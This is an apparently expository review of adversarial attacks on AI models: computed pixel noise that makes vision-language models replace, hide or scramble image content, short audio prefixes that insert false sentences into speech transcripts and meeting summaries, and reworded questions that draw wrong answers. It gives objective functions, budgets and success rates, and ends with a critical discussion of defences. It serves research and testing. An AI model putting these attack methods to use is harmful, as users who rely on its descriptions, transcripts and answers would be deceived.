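Attackers have white-box access to open vision-language models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so they don't need the surrogate models used against commercial chatbots. Researchers have used this access for three kinds of attack. Replacing makes the model describe something else, such as a cat instead of the dog in the picture. Hiding makes it miss one object but describe the rest correctly. Scrambling prevents it from interpreting the picture at all.

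In most open vision-language models, an encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A connecting layer converts these lists into visual tokens, which a language model processes with the user's question to generate an answer. Because the language model never receives the pixels, an attacker who controls the visual tokens controls all the information it gets about the picture.

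### Replacing one scene with another

Earlier replacement attacks typically used a noise budget of 8/255 or 16/255 and had limited success at 4/255, which made models look robust to weaker noise. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attribute this to weak attacks. Their own method, TokRA, compares the altered picture with a target picture position by position. It looks for the noise δ that maximises

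(1/N) Σᵢ cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(target) ), with no value of δ larger than ε

Here fᵢ is the visual token at position i, N is the number of tokens and cos is cosine similarity. Each token has to match the target's token at the same position, so the top left corner has to match the target's top left corner. As a token approaches its counterpart, it loses its original content, so the attack erases the old scene while inserting the new one. Qwen3-VL passes four sets of visual tokens to its language model, and TokRA averages over all four.

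The researchers tested 469 pairs of photographs from 102 categories. They put each question to the model in a new conversation, and counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present and denied that the original object was there. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers. Qwen3-VL gave these results:

| Noise budget | Confirmed the target | Complete replacement |
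|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The older Qwen2.5-VL was about as vulnerable, with 33.0% complete replacements at 4/255.

The middle column probably includes some answers that the noise did not cause. The researchers report no results for unaltered photographs, but a much weaker attack, at 1/255, made the model name the target in only 0.4% of pairs, and the model still confirmed the target in 8.1%. Some photographs may have contained an object of the target category, or the model may answer yes too readily.

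At 4/255, the attack partly succeeded on a further 42.4% of pairs, where the model confirmed the target but failed at least one of the other two questions. Its descriptions often combined both pictures, which the researchers call semantic fusion. Even in one complete replacement, where a dog became a cat, the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph. The language model combines the contradictory evidence it receives into one plausible scene. A strict success rule counts many such mixtures as failed attacks, although a user would still receive a false description.

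Erasing an object and inserting another are evidently separate tasks, since two comparison attacks failed in opposite ways. One computed noise to make the model answer a particular question with the target's name, but it achieved complete replacement in only about 24% of pairs, even at 16/255, mostly because the model still acknowledged the original object. The other, an adapted version of PA-Attack, never achieved complete replacement on photographs. At 16/255 the model denied the original object in 30.9% of pairs but named the target in only 0.9%.

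However, the comparison with PA-Attack is less fair than it looks. The adapted version of PA-Attack matched only the output of the encoder's last layer, which supplies one of the four sets of tokens. When Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar restricted TokRA to that set, its success at 4/255 fell from 38.2% to 12.6%. When they used only the other three sets, its success rose to 50.1%, so the main version of TokRA isn't the strongest. PA-Attack therefore probably failed partly because of where it was applied.

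Videos needed less noise than photographs. At a noise limit of 1/255, TokRA completely replaced the content of 35.9% of 128 videos but achieved almost nothing on photographs. The videos came from a different collection, so the medium may not be the only reason. Sampling more or fewer frames made little difference, but the attacker has to know which frames the model will sample, because the others contain no noise.

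These budgets measure the noise needed under ideal conditions. The researchers saved the altered files without compression, at the resolution the model uses, and did not test whether the noise survives a website's processing or transfers to another model. They also did not check GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements against human ones. On LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, the calculation did not converge within the 500 steps they allowed.

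### Why attacking the encoder is cheaper

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), of the defence and technology company Thales, made the open model Granite-Vision describe a military tank as an ambulance. They used a simpler objective than TokRA, minimising the mean squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered picture and the target. The budget was 0.05 of the brightness range, or about 13/255.

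To attack the whole model, the attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the words of the answer. This means working backwards through the language model, the connecting layer and the encoder, and holding the intermediate results in memory. An attack on the encoder stops at the encoder's output and skips the language model, which is usually by far the largest part. In the version of Qwen2.5-VL that Zini and colleagues used, the encoder has 670 million of the 3.7 billion parameters, or 18%. In FastVLM it has only 1.6%.

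On a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, the attack on the whole model used 44–47% of the memory, and the attack on the encoder used 13–16%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per picture, while the attack on the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding.

An encoder attack also saves work because the encoder processes the picture in the same way whatever the user asks. By contrast, noise computed to change the answer to "What is the main object?" may fail when a user asks for a description, so the attacker has to repeat the calculation for each task. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one altered picture for several tasks and needed about an eighth of the time of an earlier attack on the whole model. The attack was untargeted, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and reduced scores by 94.5% for captioning and 75.7% for answering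 questions.

The effect of the noise also depends on which encoder output it targets. Besides the numbers for each patch, many encoders produce a class token, which summarizes the whole picture. Language models typically receive only the patch numbers, so noise aimed at the class token affects them only indirectly. Mei and colleagues calculated that this indirect effect is at most about 3/√n of the direct one, where n is the number of patches. For an encoder with 256 patches, that is 3/16, or about 19%.

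Zini and colleagues tested four open models on 1,000 random pairs of photographs. A small language model compared one-sentence descriptions and decided whether the altered picture's description matched the target's (targeted) or differed from the original's (untargeted). At 13/255 they found:

| Model | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 | 41.2% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 99.8% |
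| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.2% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 93.0% |

Making a description wrong is much easier than choosing what it will say. The low targeted rates for the last two models are weak evidence of robustness. TokRA completely replaced the content of 33.0% of photographs on a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, with less than a third of the noise and a stricter success rule, although it took ten times as many steps. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the targeted rate stayed at about 2% when the researchers quadrupled the noise limit. Extra noise normally helps an attacker, so the unchanged rate may mean that this attack is poorly suited to the model. A tester would need to try a stronger attack before calling the model safe.

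### Hiding an object without leaving a gap

Blacking out or blurring an object to hide it stops the model from mentioning it, but the model often reports another that isn't there. In one example from *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026), blurring or masking chickens beside a fence led a model to report dogs or cows.

A less visible method works inside the encoder, where a mechanism called attention combines information from different patches of the picture. Each patch's new numbers are a weighted average of "values" from all patches. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, computed noise that lowers both the weights given to patches in a chosen region and the size of their values, so little information about the region spreads to other patches. They meant this to protect privacy by letting people share a photograph without AI models reading part of it. In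 their main experiments, they set no limit on the noise.

According to Guesmi and Shafique, such suppression causes hallucinations because the patches are still there, but their numbers no longer resemble those of any normal part of a picture. The language model has learned which things usually appear together, so it fills the gap with something plausible. When Guesmi and Shafique used VIP to hide a person in a scene with pigeons and a park bench, the model added a fire hydrant and called the scene an abstract painting.

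Their alternative, background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), makes the object's patches resemble the background. It searches for noise that satisfies three requirements in several late layers of the encoder:

- The object's patches have the same average and spread as the background patches, for each number in the list.
- Each of the object's patches is close to a weighted mixture of background patches.
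- The background patches stay as they were.

The first requirement isn't enough on its own. Suppose each patch has only two numbers, the background patches are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the object's patches are (1, 3) and (3, 1). In both groups, each number has an average of 2 and a spread of 1, so the first requirement is met exactly. But any mixture of the background patches has two equal numbers, so the object's patches still stand out. The second requirement penalises this mismatch, and the third keeps the attacker from removing it by distorting the background instead.

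Guesmi and Shafique allowed noise of 0.2, or 51/255, far more than TokRA used. They tested LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP on photographs from two standard collections, ImageNet and COCO. They counted an object as hidden if the model mentioned it in its caption for the original photograph but not in its caption for the noisy one. To count invented objects, they checked each newly mentioned object with GLIP, a separate model that locates named objects in pictures. The ranges below cover the three models.

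| Method | Hidden (ImageNet) | Invented objects (ImageNet) | Hidden (COCO) | Invented objects (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100% | 45–59% | 100% | 59–63% |
| VIP | 93–98% | 41–48% | 80–88% | 52–58% |
| BCR | 92–98% | 14–19% | 89–95% | 18–23% |

The columns for invented objects show the percentage of objects in the new captions that were invented. BCR hid objects about as reliably as VIP and led the model to invent far fewer, but the term "hallucination-free" in the paper's subtitle is an overstatement. In an underwater scene, BCR made the model report a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. Guesmi and Shafique regard this as a substitution that suits the scene, but a user would call it a false statement.

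The figures for inventions are also less reliable than those for hiding. GLIP examined the altered pictures, so the noise could have misled it too. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, the invention rate and a separate score for how many of the original objects survived add up to exactly 100%. The two measures have different definitions and denominators, so there is no reason for them to do so, and they should not count as independent evidence.

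The success rule covers only what the model leaves out of a caption. Guesmi and Shafique acknowledge that repeated yes-or-no questions about the region may still reveal the object.

### Scrambling the next word

In November 2025 Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, proposed an attack with no target picture and no object to hide. It makes the model as uncertain as possible about how to begin its answer. A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) a probability. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

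H(p) = − Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Suppose there are only four possible words and the model gives one of them a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.97 · ln 0.97 + 3 · 0.01 · ln 0.01) ≈ 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17

If noise in the picture makes all four words equally likely, the entropy rises to ln 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for four words. The attack uses the 50 most probable words, for which the maximum is about 3.9. PGD maximises the average entropy over several open models.

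The published version, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2026), reports tests on two Qwen and two LLaVA models with a screenshot of the BBC's homepage. The researchers divided the entropy for the altered screenshot by a baseline, which was the entropy for the original or for a copy with random noise, whichever was higher. Many other studies lack this random-noise control. With white-box access and a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the best setting raised entropy to 2.3 times the baseline on average. With no limit on the noise, it reached 5.1 times. On open models that weren't used to calculate the noise, the best averages were only 1.13 and 1.65 times.

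Higher entropy is not yet false output. Hoscilowicz and Janicki distinguish five ways in which the models failed:

- Blindness: the model replies that it can't see or process the image.
- Subtle errors: the model recognises the general subject but gets the details wrong or writes nothing informative.
- Language switch: the answer changes to a non-English script for no reason.
- Delusion: the model confidently describes objects that don't exist.
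- Collapse: the answer loses all coherence and repeats itself in loops.

Collapse usually occurred when entropy was highest, while subtle errors and delusions occurred with smaller increases. One likely reason for the variety is that the attack acts only on the first word of the answer. The model continues from whatever word it picks, and can fluently describe something that isn't in the picture.

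The researchers also showed altered images to seven proprietary models. With unlimited noise and the most effective step size, GPT-5.1, GPT-o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro described unrelated things. GPT-5.1, for example, described a dramatic moment in a soccer match. Grok 4 refused to help with what it called a jailbreak image, and the two Gemini models were not misled. With the noise limited to 0.01, all seven models described the website correctly.

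These results show that a pattern computed on small open models can make some commercial models hallucinate, but not that an ordinary-looking picture can do so. With unlimited noise, every pixel can take any value, so little of the screenshot may remain. Gemini 3.0 described the image as corrupted static or noise, which may have been accurate. Hoscilowicz and Janicki also don't report how the proprietary models respond to plain random static, so some of the hallucinations might have occurred without any attack. The attack's failure at 0.01 doesn't prove that commercial models resist faint noise in general, since attacks that match embeddings have fooled them at 8/255.

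Visible noise is acceptable for the researchers' intended use. A website owner could display a noisy patch to stop AI agents from using the site, much as a CAPTCHA stops simple bots. With white-box access, a patch covering about 8% of the screenshot raised entropy to 1.9 times the baseline.

### What users notice and what testers can score

Hiding is the hardest of the three for a user to notice. Scrambling is obvious because the model produces looping text or replies that there is no image. A user can spot a replacement, such as a tank described as an ambulance, by looking at the picture. But when a description omits an object, everything it does say can still be true, and ordinary descriptions often leave things out.

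*ADVEDM* (2025) likewise argues that, in cars and robots controlled by vision-language models, an attack that disrupts the whole scene tends to produce an error message, whereas one that changes a single object produces a valid but wrong decision. In its tests on five open models, noise removed a chosen object from the description in 76.8% of cases on average and preserved 66.7% of the other content, compared with only 11–19% for conventional attacks.

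Scrambling is the hardest of the three attacks to score. With replacement, the tester knows both the original and the target and can ask about each. With hiding, the tester knows which object should be missing, although counting what the model invents takes a second check. Scrambling has no expected answer, and entropy is a poor substitute because the most extreme values go with gibberish that nobody would believe, while believable falsehoods come with smaller increases. Entropy also did not predict the results on proprietary models, since the step size that raised it most on unfamiliar open models fooled none of the seven proprietary ones. The tester has to compare each answer with the picture, and do the same for the unaltered picture and for a copy with random noise.

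## Short sounds that change speech transcripts

Live speech is harder to attack than a photograph, because an attacker can't work on the words before they are spoken. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, October 2026) gets around this problem with computed sounds, most of them one to two seconds long, that an attacker plays just before somebody speaks. These sounds change what a speech recognition model writes, even though the attacker doesn't know what the person will say.

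Speech recognition models transcribe speech for captions, voice assistants and meeting notes. Someone who reads the notes later may have no recording to check them against.

### Why earlier noise had to fit the recording

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2018 starts from a finished recording. Digital sound is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second in speech recognition, and the attack computes a small change to each one. It uses a gradient that depends on the speech, so noise computed for one sentence is wrong for another. The noise also has to line up exactly with the speech. If it starts a hundredth of a second late, each change is applied 160 numbers too late.

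Liu and colleagues describe how later attacks relaxed these requirements. In 2019 Neekhara and colleagues computed "universal" noise, which works on many sentences, but the attacker still had to lay it over the whole sentence. AdvPulse, from 2020, was a sound shorter than a second that could start at any moment. Its developers tested it only on models that recognise speakers or choose among ten fixed commands.

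A prefix is a sound that comes before the speech and doesn't overlap with it, so there is nothing to line up. To make it work on unknown sentences, the attacker collects recordings of other people and looks for the prefix p that minimises

average over all recordings x of L( F(p ⊕ x), y )

Here p ⊕ x is the prefix followed by the speech, F is the model, y is the transcript the attacker wants, and L is a penalty for output that differs from y. A prefix that does well on this average can't depend on particular words or voices, so it usually works on new ones too.

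The calculation uses PGD and requires white-box access. Liu and colleagues computed a separate prefix for each model and type of attack, so the prefixes are universal across speakers and sentences but not across models.

### How a short sound can control a long transcript

Two attacks from 2024 showed that short sounds can change the transcripts produced by Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model. Like a captioning model, Whisper writes one token after another and stops when it produces an end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that, when added to the start of a recording, makes the end marker the most probable first token, so the model stops before it has written a word. They did this for eight versions of Whisper, and the attack produced empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of the test recordings. Random sounds in the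 same position had no effect. Most of the recordings on which the attack failed were long.

The second attack switches Whisper's task. Whisper can either transcribe speech or translate it into English, and its operator chooses between the two with a setting that the attacker can't access. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, made a Whisper model translate French speech although it was set to transcribe. A quiet prefix of 0.64 seconds switched about 43% of the recordings, a louder one 62%, and a much louder five-second one 98%. Each output was either entirely French, as it should have been, or entirely English, so a weaker prefix affects fewer recordings but does the same damage to each one it switches.

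### Adding, replacing and degrading text

Attacks can remove text by silencing a model or change the language by switching the model's task. GhostPrefix can also insert words that nobody said. Liu and colleagues tested it on 13 open models from four families: Wav2Vec 2.0, Whisper and the two branches of Meta's Omnilingual ASR. They computed the prefixes on one part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and tested them on another.

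In the first mode, the prefix adds a misleading cue. The attacker wants the transcript to begin with a chosen phrase and continue with whatever the model would have written without the prefix. In the digital tests, where the researchers joined the prefix and the speech in one file, the phrase was "Give me a wrong answer". An attempt succeeded if the transcript began with that phrase.

The second mode replaces the whole transcript. The attacker chooses a sentence and trains the prefix so that the model writes it and then stops, leaving out the real speech. Only an exact match counted as a success. This mode took longer prefixes, between 1.75 and 3 seconds.

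The third mode makes the transcript as wrong as possible, without aiming for any particular text. The attacker chooses a prefix that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the same speech without the prefix. A prefix chosen to change the written words directly did almost as well on some smaller models, but had little effect on the largest versions of Whisper.

| Mode | Digital tests | Over the air |
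|---|---|---|
| Adding a cue | 97.6% success (13 models) | 91.5% success (3 models) |
| Replacing the transcript | 93.4% success (8 models) | 89.5% success (2 models) |
| Degrading the transcript | word error rate 1.18 (8 models) | not tested |

The 93.4% figure may be a mistake, because the paper's results for the eight models average 94.4%. All eight generate text token by token, as Whisper does. The other five models label each short slice of sound separately. Liu and colleagues say a brief sound has only a local effect on such models, which is probably why they tested only the first mode on those five.

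The cue disturbed the rest of the transcript more on Whisper models than on others. Liu and colleagues removed the added phrase and compared what remained with the transcript of the same speech without a prefix. On average, about 3% of the words differed on the seven non-Whisper models. About 15% differed on the six Whisper models, so a careful reader might notice that something was wrong.

### How an error rate can exceed 1

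The word error rate is the standard measure of a transcript's accuracy:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words the model replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number actually spoken. If somebody says "call me tomorrow", an empty transcript has three omissions, so its error rate is 3/3 = 1. If the model instead writes "the train the train the train", it has replaced three words and added three, so the rate is 6/3 = 2. The rate can exceed 1 because there is no limit to how many words a model can add.

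GhostPrefix's average of 1.18 combines quite different results for two groups of models. The two Omnilingual models had rates of 1.81 and 1.51, so they must have added many words. The six Whisper models all had rates between 1.00 and 1.03. A rate of 1 could come from an empty transcript or from one of the right length in which every word is wrong. Liu and colleagues don't report the three kinds of error separately, so it isn't clear how much false text the Whisper models produced.

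Raina and colleagues separated omissions from other errors for recordings where their prefix shortened the transcript but didn't leave it empty. On the smallest multilingual version of Whisper, omissions made up 85.4 percentage points of the 88.4% error rate, so the model invented very little.

The error rate also depends on the text used for comparison. Raina and Gales measured a rate of 115% without any attack because they compared Whisper's French transcripts with English translations.

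### Larger models and selective prefixes

Some newer systems connect a speech encoder to a large language model so that users can give written instructions about a recording. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these systems, Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. A 0.64-second prefix silenced almost no recordings on either model, but a 3.2-second prefix silenced nearly all of them on Qwen2-Audio and 98.5% on Granite-Speech. The Granite-Speech figure fell to 46% when the model compared several candidate transcripts before choosing one.

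A prefix could also override the written instruction. When asked to translate English speech into French, Qwen2-Audio normally produced about 81% French. With the prefix, it produced almost no French and transcribed the English instead.

Ma and colleagues then made the attack selective. One prefix silenced 92.2% of recordings of women but only 14.7% of recordings of men. Another silenced 85.4% of English recordings and no French ones. A tester who used only male speakers could easily underestimate the first prefix, and one who used only French recordings would miss the second.

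### Predicting the words instead of ignoring them

A prefix works without any information about the speech that follows it. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that tries to predict that speech instead. The system records the first few seconds of a sentence, transcribes them and uses a language model, Llama 3, to guess the next words. A small network then uses the recorded sound and the text to generate noise that covers the next three seconds of speech.

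In the best case, this raised the word error rate of a Wav2Vec 2.0 model from 2% to 35.6%, with noise that had a hundredth of the speech's energy. The same network without the text reached 15.2%. These figures assume that the noise is ready instantly, but the system takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. With a delay of half a second or a second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%, depending on the settings, and using the text did not always increase it.

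Better predictions might not help much either. When the researchers replaced the predicted words with a transcript of the actual next words, the best-case error rate fell to 23.5%. The predicted text clearly improves the attack when there is no delay, but apparently not because the predictions are correct.

Noise made for Wav2Vec 2.0 had almost no effect on Whisper, and Xie and colleagues did not play the noise through a loudspeaker. For now, prefixes look like the more practical threat to live speech because they need no computation during the attack and have worked in real rooms.

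### From a file to a room

A sound played in a room reaches the microphone with echoes and background noise, and without the frequencies that the loudspeaker can't reproduce. Any of these changes can destroy a precisely computed pattern, so Liu and colleagues trained the over-the-air prefixes on simulated distortions. At each training step, they added random lengths of silence around the prefix, gave it an echo chosen at random from 271 measured in real places, cut some high and low frequencies, and mixed in faint noise. The attacker then minimises the average penalty over both recordings and distortions. Averaging over distortions is called expectation over transformation.

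They played the prefixes from a portable loudspeaker 10 or 20 centimetres from the laptop that recorded the speech. In a quiet office, the cue appeared in the transcript in 91–95% of attempts, depending on the model. In a noisier apartment, it appeared in 84–92%. In a car travelling at 40 to 50 miles per hour, the rate fell to 77–83%, and the one model tested for replacement wrote the attacker's sentence in 73% of attempts.

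These percentages come from very little speech. In the office and the apartment, the 100 attempts per model in the first mode came from playing each combination of five prefixes and two speech clips ten times. The car test used only one clip. A further test with five people talking freely, some of them non-native speakers, also had high success rates, but only on one small version of Whisper. Liu and colleagues did not report how well the attack works from across a room.

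To make the prefix less suspicious, Liu and colleagues started from a recording of a phone notification or a car horn and penalised departures from it. Twenty people then rated sounds from 1 ("completely artificial") to 5 ("completely natural"). Real everyday sounds averaged 4.1 and the prefixes between 2.4 and 2.9, which is between "mostly artificial" and "unsure". They conclude that the prefixes can plausibly blend into everyday surroundings. The ratings only weakly support this, although people in a meeting would probably pay less attention to a stray sound than participants wearing headphones in a listening test.

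### A cancelled meeting in the notes

Meetily is an open-source note-taking tool. It records a meeting, transcribes it with a Whisper model and passes the transcript to a language model, which writes a summary with decisions and tasks. Liu and colleagues played it a recording of coworkers discussing the past week's progress and agreeing who would send which report. Just before the end, a nearby loudspeaker played a prefix trained to add the sentence "Next week's meeting is cancelled."

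The transcript contained a sentence about a cancellation that nobody in the recording had said. The language model included the cancellation in its overview of the meeting and began a separate note about it. The model had no access to the sound and summarised the text correctly. As with altered photographs, the error entered at the first stage, which here was transcription.

The false sentence was also more dangerous in the summary than in the transcript. A reader of the full transcript might wonder why a cancellation appears in the middle of a conversation about sales, but a summary removes that context. Liu and colleagues present this as a single demonstration, so it doesn't indicate how often such sentences remain in summaries.

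### What is known about commercial services

In another demonstration, Liu and colleagues asked an open-source voice assistant for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played the prefix for "Give me a wrong answer". The assistant's Whisper model added the phrase, and the assistant named Albuquerque, New Mexico. (Because the added text is an instruction, this is closer to prompt injection than to a false transcript.) They did not attack any closed commercial service, but Zoom's automatic transcription happened to be running, and its transcript contained only the real question.

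Zoom's clean transcript is evidence that the prefix did not transfer to Zoom's model, at least on this occasion. The researchers take it as confirmation that people wouldn't hear the phrase, but it is weaker evidence for that.

Other studies also suggest that noise transfers less easily between speech models than between models that read images. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, computed a prefix that silenced one small version of Whisper on 95% of recordings but an even smaller version on none. Raina and colleagues trained prefixes that worked on more than one version of Whisper, but thought a prefix was unlikely to silence a model not used in its training.

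Other kinds of attack have worked on commercial services. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid commands such as "open the door" in songs, using four small open models as stand-ins for the target systems. They report a 100% success rate on transcription services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, and on Siri and Alexa with a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away. OpenAI's service was running an openly available version of Whisper at the time. The noise started as a quiet copy of a synthetic voice speaking the command, which may be why the attack worked so well on systems other than the stand-ins. The attacker has to prepare each song in advance, so the method can't change the transcript of what another person is about to say.

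*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used noise as a prompt injection to make voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral carry out unauthorised actions. The attack relied on the fact that companies often publish the models behind their services, or closely related ones. A company that builds its product on an open speech model should therefore assume that attackers can compute prefixes for it. No study described here demonstrates a working prefix against a service whose model is secret. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters the speech itself and transfers between several open models, but the paper leaves commercial services to future work.

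### Defences

Researchers have tried few defences against prefixes, and only in small experiments. Wong and Shen tested two kinds of processing on the smallest English version of Whisper. A filter that removes high frequencies weakened a silencing prefix, most strongly when it cut off sound above 6,500 to 7,000 hertz. A form of compression common in telephone networks made no difference. They ran most of their tests only once, on a small set of recordings.

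The filter would probably be less effective against GhostPrefix, whose over-the-air training already simulates the removal of high frequencies, with cut-offs above and below the range that worked best for Wong and Shen. An attack trained against a defence in this way is called an adaptive attack, and nobody has yet tested the filter against one.

Liu and colleagues observed that steady background noise, which they had also used in training, hardly reduced the success rate. They also observed that short clicks or claps on top of the prefix reduced it noticeably, but they give no figures. A service could insert such clicks itself, but this would add some delay and cause more errors in ordinary transcripts.

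They also suggest looking for the prefix directly. An attacker who reuses one sound leaves the same pattern in many recordings, so a service could compare the first second of each recording with that of the others. But the prefixes imitate phone notification sounds, which are common and also identical each time, so false alarms are likely. Nobody has measured how often they would occur.

Raina and colleagues propose transcribing the speech with several different models. The clean Zoom transcript is an accidental example of how this could work, because a sentence that appears in only one of two transcripts is worth checking. Running two models roughly doubles the cost, but this matters less for meeting notes than for live captions because the second transcript can wait until the meeting is over. The models have to be substantially different, since an attacker can train one prefix against several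 versions of Whisper at once.

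## Reworded and padded questions that produce wrong answers

Images and sounds can change by an amount too small to notice, but a reader can in principle spot every change to a text, because changing a letter means replacing it with a different one. Researchers have therefore used two other noise budgets for text. One limits how much of the text may change, for example to a few characters or words. The other allows any number of changes as long as the meaning stays the same.

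An example from *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two budgets can give different results. The question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" has the answer 12. Changing 2p to 3p alters one character, but the correct answer is now 8, so a model that replies "8" is right. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" rewords the whole sentence and still has the answer 12. A tester looking for false output needs the second budget, because a different answer isn't evidence of an error if the meaning of the question has changed.

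### Nonsense strings chosen with a gradient

A language model turns each token into an embedding, and an attacker with white-box access could add noise to the embeddings. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) did this to the open model Vicuna-7B and could make it produce 99.86% of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Somebody typing a question usually can't do the same, because they can only enter real tokens and an embedding with added noise usually doesn't match one.

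Attackers get around this by using the gradient to rank replacements. Let x be the question, y the false answer the attacker wants, eᵢ the embedding of the token at position i, and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement. The swap changes the log-probability of y by approximately

(e′ − eᵢ) · ∇ᵢ log p(y | x)

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i. The attacker computes this for the whole vocabulary, shortlists the best replacements at each position, tries a random sample of them on the model and keeps the one that works best. Then the cycle starts again. Trying the swaps is necessary because the gradient describes small steps, and replacing a token is a large one. The best-known attack of this type is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which its developers published in 2023 as a jailbreak. The idea is older: the strings in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for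 Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) also misled reading-comprehension models with a different design from the one used to compute them.

Yao and colleagues used such swaps to make two open models output chosen falsehoods. Replacing some of the tokens in a real question worked for 92.3% of questions on Vicuna-7B and 53.8% on LLaMA2-7B-chat, while starting from random tokens worked for 80.8% and 30.8%. The string "Elect doncmaz Howard pourvisor American party result South resulted turnoathon", for instance, made Vicuna output the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election. All four percentages are multiples of 1/26, so the test probably covered only 26 questions. Longer strings gave the attacker more to change, as larger images do, and the success rate on LLaMA2 rose from 23% with 10 random tokens to 65% with 30.

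The edited questions were supposed to keep their meaning, but Yao and colleagues limited only how many tokens they replaced. In a question about when the Second World War started, the attack replaced "when" with "where" and turned the ending into gibberish. Other edited questions contained clues to the false answer. The one about the founder of Apple contained "Barryentication", and Vicuna named Barry Diller.

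Such text is also fairly easy to detect. Vicuna was usually less certain about the first word of its answer when the question had been altered, so Yao and colleagues proposed that a model refuse to answer when the entropy of that word is too high. With a threshold of 1.6, Vicuna answered every original question and refused 46.1% of the nonsense strings and 61.5% of the edited questions. They didn't test this defence against an adaptive attack.

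### How SECA searches for a rewording

SECA stands for "semantically equivalent and coherent attacks". Liang and colleagues published it in October 2025 to find questions that a person might really ask. It solves this problem:

maximise log P(y* | x) over all natural rewordings x that are equivalent to the original question

Here y* is the letter of a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers chose the wrong letter to which the model already gave the highest probability. Their template ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the model writes a letter before its explanation.

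Two other language models help with the search. GPT-4.1-Nano proposes rewordings, and GPT-4.1-Mini checks them. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes three rewordings of each of the three best versions so far.
2. The search measures how probable the wrong letter is after each rewording, and discards those that don't beat the current best.
3. The checker compares the remaining rewordings with the original question and rejects any that isn't equivalent.
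4. The three most effective versions go into the next round.

The search runs for at most 30 rounds and tries up to 270 rewordings per question, which takes about two minutes. The attacker needs the model's probabilities for the answer letters but not its weights, so this is grey-box access.

The checker accepts a rewording only if it meets five conditions:

- The original and the new question each imply the other.
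- The new question adds no information beyond the original and the answer options.
- It leaves out nothing essential.
- It preserves the original meaning.
- It has the same correct answer.

In the "24 = 2p" example, the options were 4, 8, 12 and 24. The model answered the original question correctly, choosing 12 and giving a correct explanation. When the question was reworded to ask about "doubling the value of p", it chose 8 and wrote that 24/2 = 12/2 = 6/1 = 8 and that doubling 8 gives 24. The search had targeted only the letter B (8). The model wrote that letter first, then produced the false arithmetic to justify it.

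### Success rates, with and without the attack

Liang and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exams. They kept only questions for which all seven target models gave the correct letter the highest probability, which left 347 questions from 16 subjects. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1 judged the explanation to be false or to misrepresent the question. Because the models' answers varied between tries, the researchers measured how many questions led to at least one success in 1, 10 or 30 tries. They did the same for the original questions. The averages below give each subject equal weight.

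| Model | Original, 1 try | Reworded, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Llama-2-13B | under 1% | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | under 1% | 13% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |

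Rare errors look common over 30 tries, because a model that answers a question wrongly 2% of the time has a 45% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.98³⁰). This is why the two Llama 3 models gave false answers to about half of the original questions, although they favoured the correct letter every time. In the single-try columns, which are closer to what one user would experience, the rewordings raised the error rate on all seven models.

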